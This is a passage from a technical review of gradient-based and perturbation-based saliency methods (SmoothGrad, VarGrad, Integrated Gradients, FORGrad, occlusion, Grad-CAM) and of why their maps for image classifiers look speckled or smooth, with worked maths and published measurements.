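S_σ is the original score function blurred with a Gaussian over the space of possible images, in which each pixel value is one dimension. The picture itself is not blurred. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2024) proves that SmoothGrad is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of S_σ and converges to it. The paper also generalises the method to noise drawn from any suitable density p and a different blurring kernel φ, with each gradient weighted by φ(ε)/p(ε). The choice of p affects only how fast the estimate converges. The kernel alone determines the limit, so more samples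 can't correct a poorly chosen σ.

The blur smooths the derivative of the earlier rectified linear unit, max(0, x − 10), which jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 10. With σ = 1, the derivative of the blurred unit is the probability that the noisy input exceeds 10, which is 0.46 at x = 9.9 and 0.54 at x = 10.1.

When a score oscillates as a pixel's brightness changes, the blur multiplies a wave of frequency k by exp(−k²σ²/2). In the earlier example, S = sin(x) + 0.01·sin(100x), the ripple and the main trend are equally large in the derivative. With σ = 0.05, SmoothGrad keeps 99.9% of the trend and less than a hundred-thousandth of the ripple. With σ = 0.01, it keeps 61% of the ripple. Mehrpanah and colleagues describe averaging methods as low-pass filters in this sense, where the frequencies describe how the score varies with brightness, not how values vary across the image.

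A map of S_σ is a faithful account of S_σ, which isn't the network that made the decision. Mehrpanah and colleagues call the difference the explanation gap and define it as

G = ∫ ‖∇S(x) − ∇S_σ(x)‖² dx

taken over the data. The plain gradient has a gap of zero by definition. Whether a large gap is bad depends on whether the removed fluctuations matter to the decision, and the formula can't settle that.

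Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient. They expand the average in a Taylor series, which gives the original gradient map M plus terms containing its even-order derivatives:

M̂ ≈ M + (σ²/2) Σⱼ ∂²M/∂xⱼ² + …

The extra terms in this series are the smoothing, contrary to the claim that no term corresponds to it. For M = cos(kx), the series is M·(1 − k²σ²/2 + k⁴σ⁴/8 − …), which sums to M·exp(−k²σ²/2), the same damped wave as before.

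The series also fits real networks poorly. A rectified linear unit has no curvature except at its kink, so at x = 9.9 every derivative is zero and the series gives zero, whereas SmoothGrad gives 0.46. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that most networks are only piecewise differentiable, but argue that smooth functions can approximate them.

### The same map from outputs alone

SmoothGrad's limit doesn't require gradients at all. For a single pixel, let φ(ε) be the Gaussian density of the noise. Its derivative is −(ε/σ²)·φ(ε), so integrating by parts gives

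∫ S′(x + ε) φ(ε) dε = (1/σ²) ∫ ε S(x + ε) φ(ε) dε

With many pixels, the same step applies to each one:

E[∂S/∂xᵢ(x + ε)] = E[εᵢ · S(x + ε)] / σ²

The right-hand side uses only the noise and the network's outputs. If the score tends to be higher in copies where the noise makes pixel i brighter, the pixel gets a positive value. This identity is called Stein's lemma.

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, connect SmoothGrad with LIME, a perturbation-based method that fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of an input. Their variant, C-LIME, adds Gaussian noise to the input and fits a linear model by ordinary least squares, without LIME's distance weighting or its penalty on complicated explanations. They prove that the fitted weights and the SmoothGrad map have the same expected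 value when both use the same noise distribution.

A gradient-based method and a perturbation-based method can converge to the same map, including its speckle. The map's smoothness depends on which pixels change together. C-LIME changes each pixel randomly and independently, while occlusion changes a whole patch at once.

SmoothGrad needs far fewer runs than the output-based average, however, because one backward pass returns a derivative for every pixel, while one forward pass returns a single number. Suppose the score is linear in d pixel values, with weights that all have the same size |w|. SmoothGrad then gives the exact weights from one noisy copy. The output-based average, even after subtracting the mean score, has a variance of (d + 1)w²/n for each pixel, because the noise in every other pixel also changes the score. Reducing the error to a tenth of the weight takes about 100(d + 1)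 runs, or 15 million for the colour image above. With too few runs, this perturbation-based map would also be speckled, because the errors of neighbouring pixels are almost uncorrelated. If the pixels in each of 49 regions shifted together instead, about 5,000 runs would be enough.

Agarwal and colleagues show that the number of noisy copies sufficient for SmoothGrad grows with the logarithm of d, the number of input features. Their bound for C-LIME has an additional factor of d.

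Their 2021 experiments were on a far smaller scale than image classification. They used an artificial dataset with two features, financial data on 10,503 Polish companies, and records of 12,330 online shopping sessions. Neither real dataset had more than 15 features, and the classifiers had two hidden layers of ten units. The average distance between the SmoothGrad and C-LIME explanations shrank as the number of perturbations grew, and was already small at about 100. This is unsurprising with so few features, and gives little indication of how many runs a photograph would need. Convergence was slower for a less well trained network (86% accuracy instead of 96%). It was faster with less noise, although their bound for C-LIME implies that very small noise should require more samples. They suspect that their worst-case analysis is too pessimistic there.

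Agarwal and colleagues also prove that if the gradient's length never exceeds G, moving the input by a small distance changes the SmoothGrad explanation by at most a constant times that distance. The constant is proportional to G/σ and doesn't depend on the number of pixels. They give it as G/(2σ), which is slightly too small. For S(x) = |x|, where G = 1, the SmoothGrad value changes at a rate of about 0.8/σ at x = 0. More noise therefore gives a better guarantee that similar images will have similar maps, but it doesn't guarantee that neighbouring pixels in one map will have similar values.

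### Sampling error and the roughness that remains

A SmoothGrad map contains the gradient of the blurred score plus an error from using finitely many noisy copies. If a pixel's derivative has a standard deviation of s across n copies, the standard error of its average is s/√n. That is 14% of s with 50 copies and 7% with 200. Halving the error takes four times as many copies, which is probably why Smilkov and colleagues saw so little change after 50.

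The limit can be rough too. Take two neighbouring pixels whose derivatives average +0.3 and −0.3 over all possible copies, with a standard deviation of 1 and independent fluctuations. The expected squared difference between their values in the map is

0.6² + 2/n

This is 2.36 for a single copy, and nearly all of it comes from random fluctuation. With 50 copies it falls to 0.40, and 0.36 of that would remain no matter how many more copies were added.

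Running SmoothGrad twice with fresh noise shows which speckle is sampling error, because that speckle differs between the two maps. Apart from chance agreement, speckle that appears in both maps would remain however many noisy copies were averaged. Comparing maps from 50 and 200 copies would be less clear, since both contain sampling error but in different amounts.

In the extreme case where gradients at different noisy copies were completely unrelated and averaged to zero, as shattering would suggest for a very deep plain network with random weights, averaging more copies would bring the map closer to blank. An average of 50 copies would contain only sampling error, about seven times weaker than a single gradient map. Rescaling it for display would restore the contrast, and it would look as speckled as before.

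### Rough weights stay rough

For a linear classifier, S(x) = w·x + b, the gradient is w at every image. Each noisy copy has the same gradient, so SmoothGrad returns

M̂(x) = (1/n) Σₖ w = w

for any noise level and any number of copies. If the weights are random numbers with no relation between neighbours, the SmoothGrad map is exactly as speckled as the gradient map. A 15 × 15 patch mean, by contrast, reduced the variance of such noise to 1/225.

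SmoothGrad averages the derivative ∂S/∂xᵢ over noisy copies of the image, separately for each pixel i. A spatial blur averages the derivatives of pixel i and its neighbours in a single image.

Averaging over noisy copies of the image can leave the map's pattern unchanged even when the network is nonlinear. If the network passes w·x + b through a curve g, such as the sigmoid that converts a score into a probability, the gradient is g′(w·x + b)·w. Averaging changes only the number multiplying w, so the map looks identical after rescaling. Agarwal and colleagues' proof for linear functions also covers this case. NoiseGrad, a method related to SmoothGrad, multiplies the network's weights by random factors averaging 1 instead of adding noise to the image. It also returns w in expectation for a linear model.

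SmoothGrad visibly reduces speckle in real networks because part of the speckle comes from units that switch on and off, and their states vary between the noisy copies it averages. Take a max-pooling unit that outputs the larger of two neighbouring pixels, x₁ and x₂. The larger pixel has a derivative of 1 and the other has 0. If x₁ is 0.52 and x₂ is 0.50, this small difference in brightness produces the maximum contrast in the gradient map. With a noise level of 0.1, x₁ is larger in only 56% of copies, so the averaged derivatives are 0.56 and 0.44. If x₁ is 0.80 instead, it is larger in 98% of copies, and averaging barely changes the contrast.

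This may help to explain why SmoothGrad improved the maps most when the object stood against a uniform background. Smilkov and colleagues noticed this pattern when they inspected 200 images, but left the reason open. Neighbouring values in a uniform region are nearly equal, so noise easily changes which is largest, whereas in a textured region the same pixels keep the largest values.

Averaging keeps whatever stays the same across the copies, including fine patterns in the first layer's filters, which don't depend on the image.

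### SquareGrad and VarGrad

Two variants keep the noisy copies but replace the mean. Write gᵢ(k) for the derivative of pixel i in copy k, and ḡᵢ for its average over the copies, which is the SmoothGrad value. Then

SquareGradᵢ = (1/n) Σₖ gᵢ(k)²

VarGradᵢ = (1/n) Σₖ gᵢ(k)² − ḡᵢ²

SquareGrad is therefore VarGrad plus the square of SmoothGrad. Four possible pixels, each with four noisy copies, show how the results differ:

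| Derivatives in four copies | SmoothGrad | SquareGrad | VarGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 2, −2, 2, −2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 3, 1, 3, 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Opposite signs cancel in a mean, so the pixel in the second row disappears from the SmoothGrad map although the network's output is highly sensitive to it in every copy. SquareGrad measures the typical strength of this sensitivity, regardless of sign. VarGrad measures how much the sensitivity varies between copies, which SmoothGrad averages out as noise. For a linear classifier, VarGrad is zero everywhere, even at the pixels that determine the decision.

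For a smooth network and small noise, a short calculation shows what VarGrad responds to. The derivative of pixel i changes by approximately Σⱼ Hᵢⱼεⱼ, where Hᵢⱼ is the second derivative ∂²S/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ. The variance of this sum is

VarGradᵢ ≈ σ² Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ²

VarGrad gives a pixel a high value if the pixel's effect depends strongly on its own brightness or on the brightness of other pixels. This agrees with the leading term of the longer series by Seo and colleagues, which contains no first derivatives. They conclude that VarGrad is independent of the gradient, which is correct in the sense that adding any linear function to the score changes the gradient map but not VarGrad. Their further claim that VarGrad isn't related to the gradient map is misleading. In the sigmoid example, gᵢ is wᵢ times a factor common to all pixels, so VarGrad is proportional to wᵢ² and ranks the pixels exactly as the size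 of the gradient does.

Squaring the derivatives before averaging can also make a map look less speckled without blurring it. Suppose that the derivatives of all pixels in a region fluctuate around zero with the same standard deviation s. The SmoothGrad values are then small random numbers, and neighbours often have opposite signs. The SquareGrad values are all close to s², with a scatter of about √(2/50), or 20%, for Gaussian fluctuations and 50 noisy copies. The region therefore looks fairly even, although the individual derivatives differ from pixel to pixel.

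Squaring also exaggerates differences between pixels. If one pixel's derivative is ten times another's in every copy, its SquareGrad value is a hundred times the other's. This probably contributes to the sparse look of Seo and colleagues' VarGrad maps. It also causes problems for any roughness or stability measure that depends on the map's scale.

### Averages along a path

Integrated Gradients averages over a different set of images. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) gives its usual formula, which for pixel i and baseline x̄ is

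IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂xᵢ(x̄ + α(x − x̄)) dα

Software replaces the integral with a sum over a few dozen steps. The calculation adds no random noise, so repeating it gives the same map, but using too few steps can miss changes in the gradient between steps.

As with SmoothGrad, the average is taken separately at each pixel. For a linear classifier, the attribution for pixel i is wᵢ(xᵢ − x̄ᵢ), which keeps the roughness of the weights and adds the texture of the photograph.

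The gradients along the path can also differ little from one another. With a baseline of zero, every image on the path is a dimmed version of the original. In a network of convolutions, rectified linear units and max-pooling with no bias terms (constants added to the units' inputs), dimming the image by half halves the input to every unit. No unit switches on or off, max-pooling selects the same inputs, and the gradient stays the same along the whole path. Averaging fifty gradients then gives the same result as using one, and Integrated Gradients is identical to gradient times input. Most real networks have biases, so their gradients change along the path, but dimming all pixels in proportion still alters the pattern of active units less freely than independent noise does. In the trained networks that Mehrpanah and colleagues measured, Integrated Gradients changed the expected frequency of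 the maps less than SmoothGrad did, which is consistent with this.

The two averages can be combined by computing Integrated Gradients for several noisy copies of the image and averaging the results, which uses several paths instead of one. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* uses a similar combination to reduce gradient noise further, and Smilkov and colleagues found that combining the averages made the maps look more coherent. However, the number of gradients multiplies, so fifty copies with fifty steps each require 2,500 backward passes. For the linear classifier, the noise also averages out of the multiplication, and the expected map is again wᵢ(xᵢ − x̄ᵢ).

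### Filtering across the image

FORGrad, by Muzellec and colleagues (2024), does mix neighbouring pixels. The name is short for "Fourier Reparation of the Gradients", and the filter works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the score with respect to the image.
2. Apply a Fourier transform to the gradient map.
3. Set the strength of every wave above a cut-off frequency to zero.
4. Apply the inverse transform to get a smoother gradient.
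5. Continue with the chosen attribution method, for example by averaging over noisy copies or multiplying by the image.

On a linear classifier with random weights, low-pass filtering succeeds where SmoothGrad fails. Independent noise has equal expected power at all frequencies, so the fraction of noise variance that remains equals the fraction of frequencies the filter keeps. Muzellec and colleagues show an example in which the best cut-off is 10. They label the scale in cycles per image, but it assigns 224 to an unfiltered map, and 224 pixels can hold at most 112 cycles in each direction. The cut-off is therefore probably the full width of the retained band, counting positive and negative frequencies. Keeping a 10 × 10 band out of 224 × 224 leaves 0.2% of the noise variance, compared with 0.4% for the mean of a 15 × 15 patch. It also removes any real detail much finer than 45 pixels.

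They test a range of cut-offs on 1,280 ImageNet images and choose the one that gives the filtered maps the highest average faithfulness score. They repeat this for every combination of network and attribution method, because the best cut-off depends on both. They then evaluate the maps on other images.

The search for a cut-off includes the option of no filtering, so it cannot lower the average faithfulness score on the images used for the search. It also doesn't include a check of what the discarded frequencies contain. Muzellec and colleagues report that the cut-off with the best faithfulness score often differs from the one with the best μFidelity. This second automated score measures how well attributions correlate with the effect of removing random sets of pixels. The chosen cut-off therefore depends on the score used and doesn't mark a natural boundary between signal and noise in the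 network.

Applying the filter before rather than after the other steps can also change the map completely if the method takes absolute values, squares the gradient or multiplies it by the image. The order makes no difference in principle for SmoothGrad, since averaging and filtering are both linear.

The order of filtering and multiplication matters for the fabric classifier, whose weights alternate in sign to match the light and dark threads. FORGrad filters the weights first, so they cancel to almost zero, and multiplying them by the image gives an almost blank map. If the multiplication comes first, the products all have the same sign, and blurring the map leaves an even bright area over the fabric. In a linear model, averaging the products wᵢ(xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) over a patch gives exactly the patch's occlusion score divided by its number of pixels.

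Filtering first also leaves the photograph's edges in the map, because the multiplication comes after the filter.

Muzellec and colleagues compared both orders on a ResNet50, and filtering the gradient gave higher faithfulness scores for most methods, including SmoothGrad. The order shouldn't matter for a pure average, so the SmoothGrad result suggests that their implementation includes a nonlinear step, such as taking absolute values, or that the cut-offs differed. The fabric example is invented, and their networks may rarely depend on patterns that cancel in this way.

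*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) applies a Gaussian blur to finished maps from Integrated Gradients and input times gradient, and compares them with SmoothGrad versions of the same methods. In a test that arranges several images in a grid and checks whether the attributions fall on the right one, the blurred maps generally did better. Blurring didn't help input times gradient on a ResNet18 network, possibly because of the network's batch normalisation layers. In another test, blurring lowered the scores somewhat because it spread attributions into neighbouring images of the grid. Blurring needs only one map, while SmoothGrad needs one for every noisy copy of the input.

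## Measured roughness of maps from trained classifiers

If covering whole patches removes most of the fine variation in a map, the effect should be visible in maps from trained classifiers. Muzellec and colleagues looked for this effect in 2024 by comparing the Fourier spectra of gradient-based and perturbation-based maps. Mehrpanah and colleagues published expected frequencies for individual methods in 2025 but didn't include occlusion or any other perturbation-based method, so the evidence comparing the two families comes mostly from the 2024 work.

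### Spectra by family

Muzellec and colleagues used three ImageNet classifiers: ResNet50V2 (a 50-layer convolutional network with skip connections), ConvNeXt (a more recent convolutional network) and a vision transformer (ViT). Their gradient-based methods include the plain gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and its variants, and guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass. Their perturbation methods are occlusion, RISE, Sobol and HSIC, which scores a region by how strongly the network's output depends statistically on whether the region is masked.

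On ResNet50V2, averaged over 1,000 images, the gradient-based maps had the most high-frequency content and the perturbation-based maps the least, with Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ in between. The gradient-based maps had appreciable strength at almost every frequency, while the other maps were concentrated at low frequencies. Muzellec and colleagues report consistent results for ConvNeXt and the ViT, but the two-dimensional spectra in their appendix come only from ResNet50V2.

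Muzellec and colleagues use "lower" in two senses when they compare slopes. Suppose the strength of the waves in one set of maps falls from 10 to 1 over 90 cycles per image, a slope of −0.1, and in another set it falls from 6 to 4.2, a slope of −0.02. The second set is rougher, and its slope is the higher number but smaller in size. The paper says that gradient-based methods have a "lower" slope than perturbation-based ones, which fits its spectra only if "lower" means smaller in size. In an appendix caption about pooling, "lower" goes with less high-frequency content, so there it must mean more negative. The caption to the two-dimensional spectra also swaps the two families of methods, but the rest of the paper makes clear that the gradient-based maps were rougher.

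They plot the slopes without tabulating them, so the result ranks the families by roughness but doesn't estimate how much rougher one is than another. The slope may also depend on the scale of the maps, because they define it without mentioning logarithms or rescaling. If they fitted the line to raw strengths, multiplying a map by ten would change its slope from −0.1 to −1 without changing how the map looks. The shapes of the spectra are better evidence than the slopes.

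Grad-CAM's position is a little surprising, because its map on a ResNet50 starts as a 7 × 7 grid, which is coarser than most occlusion maps and might be expected to be the smoothest. The method of enlargement could be part of the reason. Copying each of the 49 values across a block of pixels produces sharp edges between blocks, which contain high frequencies. RISE, by contrast, averages thousands of masks, which blurs any edges in them.

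### Expected frequency by method

Mehrpanah and colleagues measured the roughness of maps from three networks, averaging across 1,000 images for each. One is a small, plain convolutional network with ReLUs, trained on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. In their standard setup for this dataset, it has five layers and training stops at 60% validation accuracy. The other two, a ResNet50 and a ViT, were pretrained on ImageNet. The values below are in the paper's scaled units, and lower means smoother.

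| Method | Small ReLU network | ResNet50 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 0.390 | 0.263 | 0.222 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.247 | 0.221 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.396 | 0.253 | 0.221 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.394 | 0.254 | 0.224 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.394 | 0.282 | undefined |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.300 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 1.133 (probably 0.133) | 0.181 |

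DeepLIFT compares the network's activations with those for a reference input. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the score among the units of each layer, working backward one layer at a time until it reaches the pixels.

SmoothGrad lowers the expected frequency by 27% on the small network, 6% on the ResNet50 and less than 1% on the ViT. So it may not remove speckle on every architecture, despite its reputation for doing so. Mehrpanah and colleagues also trained two ViTs from scratch, one with ReLU and one with GELU, and SmoothGrad left their expected frequencies unchanged to three decimal places (0.239 and 0.248). GELU alone therefore can't explain the lack of effect on transformers.

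Skip connections may explain why SmoothGrad seemed to have little effect on the ResNet50. In the random networks that Balduzzi and colleagues studied, skip connections kept the gradients for different inputs more alike, and averaging similar gradients removes little. SmoothGrad's settings could also explain the result, but Mehrpanah and colleagues don't state the noise level or the number of noisy copies. Too little noise would leave the gradients nearly unchanged, and too few copies would leave sampling error in the average, so either could make SmoothGrad look ineffective.

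Integrated Gradients even raised the expected frequency slightly on the small network, perhaps because of the photograph's edges.

Differences between columns are harder to interpret than differences within a column. The small network differs from the ResNet50 in depth, training data and accuracy, and Mehrpanah and colleagues recommend using the change in expected frequency mainly to compare explanation methods. They also omit standard deviations, which they describe as vanishingly small. Without them, readers can't tell whether the drop from 0.222 to 0.221 is real, though a difference that small wouldn't matter to anyone looking at the maps.

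The results for transformers agree with Muzellec and colleagues' finding that filtering out high frequencies helped their ViT less than their convolutional networks. They attribute this to the ViT's smoother gradients and its lack of max-pooling and striding.

### The Grad-CAM value of 1.133

If the 1.133 figure is correct, Grad-CAM's maps on the ResNet50 had more than four times the expected frequency of the gradient maps, which is implausible to anyone who has seen the two side by side.

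The rank normalisation, which puts each pixel's rank on a scale from 0 to 1, could produce an effect in this direction. Grad-CAM usually sets negative values to zero, so much of the map may consist of tied pixels. The background stays flat if the software gives tied pixels the same rank, but turns into noise if it breaks ties at random.

It isn't hard to work out how much noise this would add. Let p be the fraction of tied pixels. Their ranks are then random numbers between 0 and p, with variance p²/12, and they make up a fraction p of the map. The ranks of all pixels together have a variance of 1/12. The noise therefore accounts for

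p · (p²/12) / (1/12) = p³

of the map's total variance. That is an eighth if half the pixels are tied, and about half if 80% are tied. The effect on the expected frequency would be smaller, because Mehrpanah and colleagues average the power over all directions at each frequency instead of adding it up, which gives less weight to the numerous high-frequency waves.

Averaging over 1,000 images makes the estimate more precise, but if every Grad-CAM map has a noisy background after ranking, the average spectrum will still include that noise.

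Even so, ranking probably doesn't explain the 1.133, because Mehrpanah and colleagues also ranked the maps from the other two networks, where Grad-CAM had a lower expected frequency than the gradient map. The stronger evidence is the change in expected frequency that each method causes, which they list as an estimate of the explanation gap. For Grad-CAM on the ResNet50, the change is 0.130, which is exactly the difference between the gradient map's 0.263 and 0.133. With 1.133, the difference would be 0.870. The leading 1 is almost certainly an error, which could have come from the typesetting or from converting the paper to text.

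The same thing happens in the comparison of the two ViTs trained from scratch. For Grad-CAM, the GELU version has a value of 1.197 and a gap of 0.033, while the ReLU version has a value of 0.205 and a gap of 0.051. If the first value is really 0.197, the gaps should be 0.051 and 0.034, so the listed gaps are swapped, apart from rounding. The gaps for guided backpropagation are also swapped.

If Grad-CAM's value on the ResNet50 is 0.133 instead of 1.133, its expected frequency is about half that of the gradient map. Grad-CAM would then also be the smoothest method on that network, which matches how smooth its maps look.

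Ranking may still distort some of the other values. On the small network, Grad-CAM's expected frequency (0.293) is slightly above SmoothGrad's (0.286), although Grad-CAM's maps come from a coarser layer. On the ResNet50, guided backpropagation raises the expected frequency by 12%. Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation both discard negative values and can leave large areas at or near zero, where ranking magnifies tiny differences. Recomputing the spectra without ranking would test this. Mehrpanah and colleagues acknowledge that ranking is very sensitive to small variations, but prefer it because it gives clearer trends than dividing by the largest value or by the map's overall size.

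### Resolution fixed in advance

A perturbation-based map can be smooth because of the network's behavior or because of choices made in producing the map, and the spectra don't distinguish between these causes.

In a linear model, sliding a patch over the image multiplies each wave in the map by a factor that depends only on the size of the patch. For a patch k pixels wide and a horizontal wave that repeats every L pixels, this factor is

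|sin(πk/L) / (k · sin(π/L))|

With a 15-pixel patch, a wave 45 pixels long keeps 83% of its strength, a wave 15 pixels long disappears, and a wave 4 pixels long keeps 7%. In occlusion as Muzellec and colleagues describe it, the software then assigns each score to all the pixels under the patch. If it averages the scores where patches overlap, the same factor applies again and the 4-pixel wave keeps 0.4%. The patch alone can therefore produce a steep slope.

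The number of scores also limits the spatial frequencies a map can represent. Muzellec and colleagues list about 1,024 runs of the network for an occlusion map. If that means a 32 × 32 grid, the scores can represent at most 16 cycles per image in each direction. A 7 × 7 Grad-CAM grid can represent at most 3.5, and a gradient map of 224 × 224 pixels can represent 112. Most of the gradient map's frequency range is therefore above the limits of the other two methods, and anything their maps contain in that range comes from enlarging them.

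Other measurements have the same problem. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) ran 13 attribution methods on eight networks, using the same 1,000 images. They computed sparseness, which measures how far a map concentrates its attribution in a few pixels, not how speckled it is. On a ResNet-50, LIME had the highest sparseness (0.76) and RISE the lowest (0.03), although both are perturbation-based and coarse. The gradient map (0.46) and the occlusion map (0.51) were close together. Nishankar and colleagues warn that a method working with superpixels or a 7 × 7 grid can score higher merely because its units are larger, so comparisons between methods of different resolution are confounded. This warning applies at least as much to spectra.

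A fair comparison would bring both maps to the same resolution. With the same patch size, stride and baseline value for both, it could go as follows:

1. Compute the occlusion scores.
2. Multiply each pixel's gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline value, keeping the sign.
3. Add up these products within the patch at every position that the occlusion patch visited.
4. Enlarge both sets of scores in the same way and compare their spectra.

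The two maps would be identical for a linear classifier, so any difference in a real network would come from its nonlinearity, not from the patch. Nobody seems to have published this comparison.

The filtered gradients of Muzellec and colleagues come closest. After filtering, the gradient-based methods have much less high-frequency content and are more like the perturbation-based ones. But any filter that removes high frequencies would have this effect, and the cut-off with the best faithfulness score doesn't necessarily match the resolution of any occlusion patch.

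### Smooth maps can still mislead

A smooth map can be unrelated to the network's decision. As a control, Muzellec and colleagues made such maps by placing a Gaussian blob at a random position in an empty image. The blobs contain almost no high frequencies, so they would score as smoother than any gradient map on a measure of roughness. Their average faithfulness score across 1,000 blobs was −0.018, compared with 0.189 for gradient maps.

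Smooth maps from real methods can also change a lot between similar images, so the smoothness of an occlusion map is a poor guide to its stability. In the stability scores of Nishankar and colleagues, where lower is better, occlusion did somewhat worse than the plain gradient on the ResNet-50 (0.94 against 0.77) but much better on a ViT (1.00 against 2.69).

Grad-CAM is more worrying because its maps, which are enlarged from a coarse grid, look smooth even when their brightest point misses the object. On the ResNet-50, that point lay inside the object's bounding box for 98% of images. On EfficientViT-B2, a transformer whose attention takes less computation, it did so for only 55%, compared with about 60% for a random point. A map that misses the object isn't necessarily wrong, because the classifier may be using the background. But Nishankar and colleagues found that EfficientViT's last-layer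 features varied much less across the image than those of Swin, another transformer, and they attribute the misplaced peaks to this. If they are right, the map's clear, smooth peak is a poor guide to what the network used.

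## Experiments that change the network

Averaging and filtering leave the network unchanged. Researchers can also change its layers or training and check whether the gradient maps become smoother. These experiments can identify causes of speckle, which measurements of existing networks can't do. But a network with different pooling or training is a different classifier, so its gradient map explains its own decisions, not the original network's.

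### Max-pooling and average-pooling

Most convolutional networks shrink their feature maps several times between the image and the class scores. One way is pooling, which replaces each small window of values with a single number. During backpropagation, the layer has to divide that number's derivative among the values in the window. Here is a 2 × 2 window with a derivative of 1 arriving from the layer above:

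```
values      max-pooling    average-pooling
0.3  0.9    0  1           0.25  0.25
0.1  0.5    0  0           0.25  0.25
```

As in the earlier two-pixel example, max-pooling gives the whole derivative to the largest value. Average-pooling depends equally on all four values, so each receives a quarter. If every window in a feature map gets a derivative of 1, max-pooling passes back scattered ones among zeros, with a variance of 3/16, while average-pooling passes back 1/4 everywhere.

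VGG16 has five max-pooling layers. If nothing lay between them, only one pixel in 4⁵ = 1,024 would have a nonzero derivative. The convolutions between them partly fill the gaps, because a 3 × 3 convolution spreads each derivative over nine positions.

In 2024, Muzellec and colleagues followed the gradient backwards through ResNet50V2 and VGG16 and computed its spectrum at every layer. In both networks, high-frequency content rose sharply at the downsampling layers, where the gradients showed a visible checkerboard. Between these layers, the convolutions in VGG16 made the gradient smoother again, while in the ResNet it stayed about as rough. Replacing max-pooling with average-pooling greatly reduced the high-frequency content. In VGG16, the average-pooling layers left less of it than the convolutions did.

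The measurement gave nearly the same pattern of jumps when it was repeated on untrained networks with random weights. An untrained network has learned nothing that its speckle could represent, so much of the roughness comes from the architecture. The speckle of a trained network may still be meaningful, because training adjusts the weights to an architecture that already selects single pixels.

The ResNet experiment doesn't isolate the effect of max-pooling, because the modified network also had average-pooling in place of its strided convolutions, which skip positions as they move across the feature map. A test on VGG16 kept max-pooling and varied only the stride. With a stride of 1, the windows overlap and each value has four chances to be the largest, and Muzellec and colleagues found less high-frequency content than with a stride of 2. A stride of 4 produced no more than a stride of 2.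 This is a little surprising, because a 2 × 2 window that moves four pixels at a time misses three quarters of the values. The measure may explain the result, since a map of randomly scattered spikes has a flat spectrum whether the spikes are dense or sparse.

### Strided convolutions

A convolution with a stride of 2 can produce a checkerboard without selecting a maximum. Suppose the filter is 3 pixels wide. Along one row, its windows cover pixels 0 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 6 and so on, so the even-numbered pixels fall under two windows and the odd-numbered ones under one. In two dimensions, the number of windows over each pixel is

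```
4 2 4 2
2 1 2 1
4 2 4 2
2 1 2 1
```

If all nine weights of the filter are 1 and every output has a derivative of 1, this grid is also the gradient. With a stride of 1, every pixel away from the border would fall under nine windows, so those pixels would all have the same gradient.

With unequal weights, a pixel under four windows receives the sum of the filter's four corner weights. A pixel under two windows receives the sum of two opposite edge weights, and a pixel under one window receives the centre weight. The checkerboard disappears if these three values are equal, as they are for the blur filter with rows (¼, ½, ¼), (½, 1, ½) and (¼, ½, ¼). Striding therefore doesn't have to produce a checkerboard, but nothing in ordinary training pushes the weights towards this balance.

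Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Deep Saliency*, give an example with no overlap at all. Their 2 × 2 filter has three weights of 1 and one of −1, and moves two pixels at a time over an image of ones. Every pixel falls under exactly one window, yet a quarter of the derivatives are −1 and the rest are 1, in a regular pattern. They tested three ways to remove such patterns:

- **Averaged gradient.** At each strided convolution, average the gradient with three copies of itself, shifted by one pixel horizontally, vertically and diagonally. The network's predictions don't change.
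- **Averaged output.** Run each strided convolution on the four shifted versions of its input and average the results. This gives the smoother gradient automatically but changes the predictions.
- **Trained replacement.** Replace each strided convolution with two ordinary convolutions and a bilinear downsampling step between them, and train these to reproduce the original layer's output. The rest of the network stays frozen.

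In the grid above, every group of four neighbours contains 4, 2, 2 and 1, so averaging the gradient gives 2.25 everywhere. This averaging acts as a small low-pass filter at each downsampling layer.

The table shows accuracy on ImageNet (in percent) and the reduction in the total variation of gradient maps, averaged over hidden layers.

| Network | Original accuracy | Trained replacement | Averaged output | Reduction, trained replacement | Reduction, averaged gradient | Reduction, averaged output |
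|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 73.29 | 73.12 | 53.25 | 11.1% | 18.7% | 21.5% |
| ResNet50 | 76.15 | 76.05 | 73.00 | 8.2% | 13.2% | 16.3% |
| Robust ResNet50 | 57.89 | 57.86 | 56.10 | 14.1% | 18.7% | 20.7% |

The trained replacement is almost as accurate as the original, so the checkerboard isn't necessary for good classification. The replacement's predictions do differ slightly from the original's. On the ResNet34, the changes in the predicted probabilities, summed over all classes, averaged about 0.095 per image.

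Averaging the gradient leaves the predictions unchanged, but the resulting map is no longer the gradient of the original network. The closest actual network is the one with the same averaging built into its outputs, and on the ResNet34 this network loses 20 percentage points of accuracy. The smoother map may therefore describe a classifier too inaccurate to use.

These reductions are for hidden-layer maps, where each value describes a feature map position rather than an image pixel. Herdt and colleagues also left the first strided convolution in each network unchanged, because they didn't need a gradient below it. So the effect on pixel maps could be larger or smaller. Even in the hidden layers, about 80% or more of the total variation remained on these three networks. Some of what remained is presumably real structure, but downsampling doesn't appear to cause most of the roughness.

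### Smoother activation functions

ReLUs are the other obvious suspect because their derivatives jump from 0 to 1. In 2025, Mehrpanah and colleagues trained networks with softplus, a rounded version of the ReLU:

softplus(x) = (1/β) · ln(1 + e^(βx))

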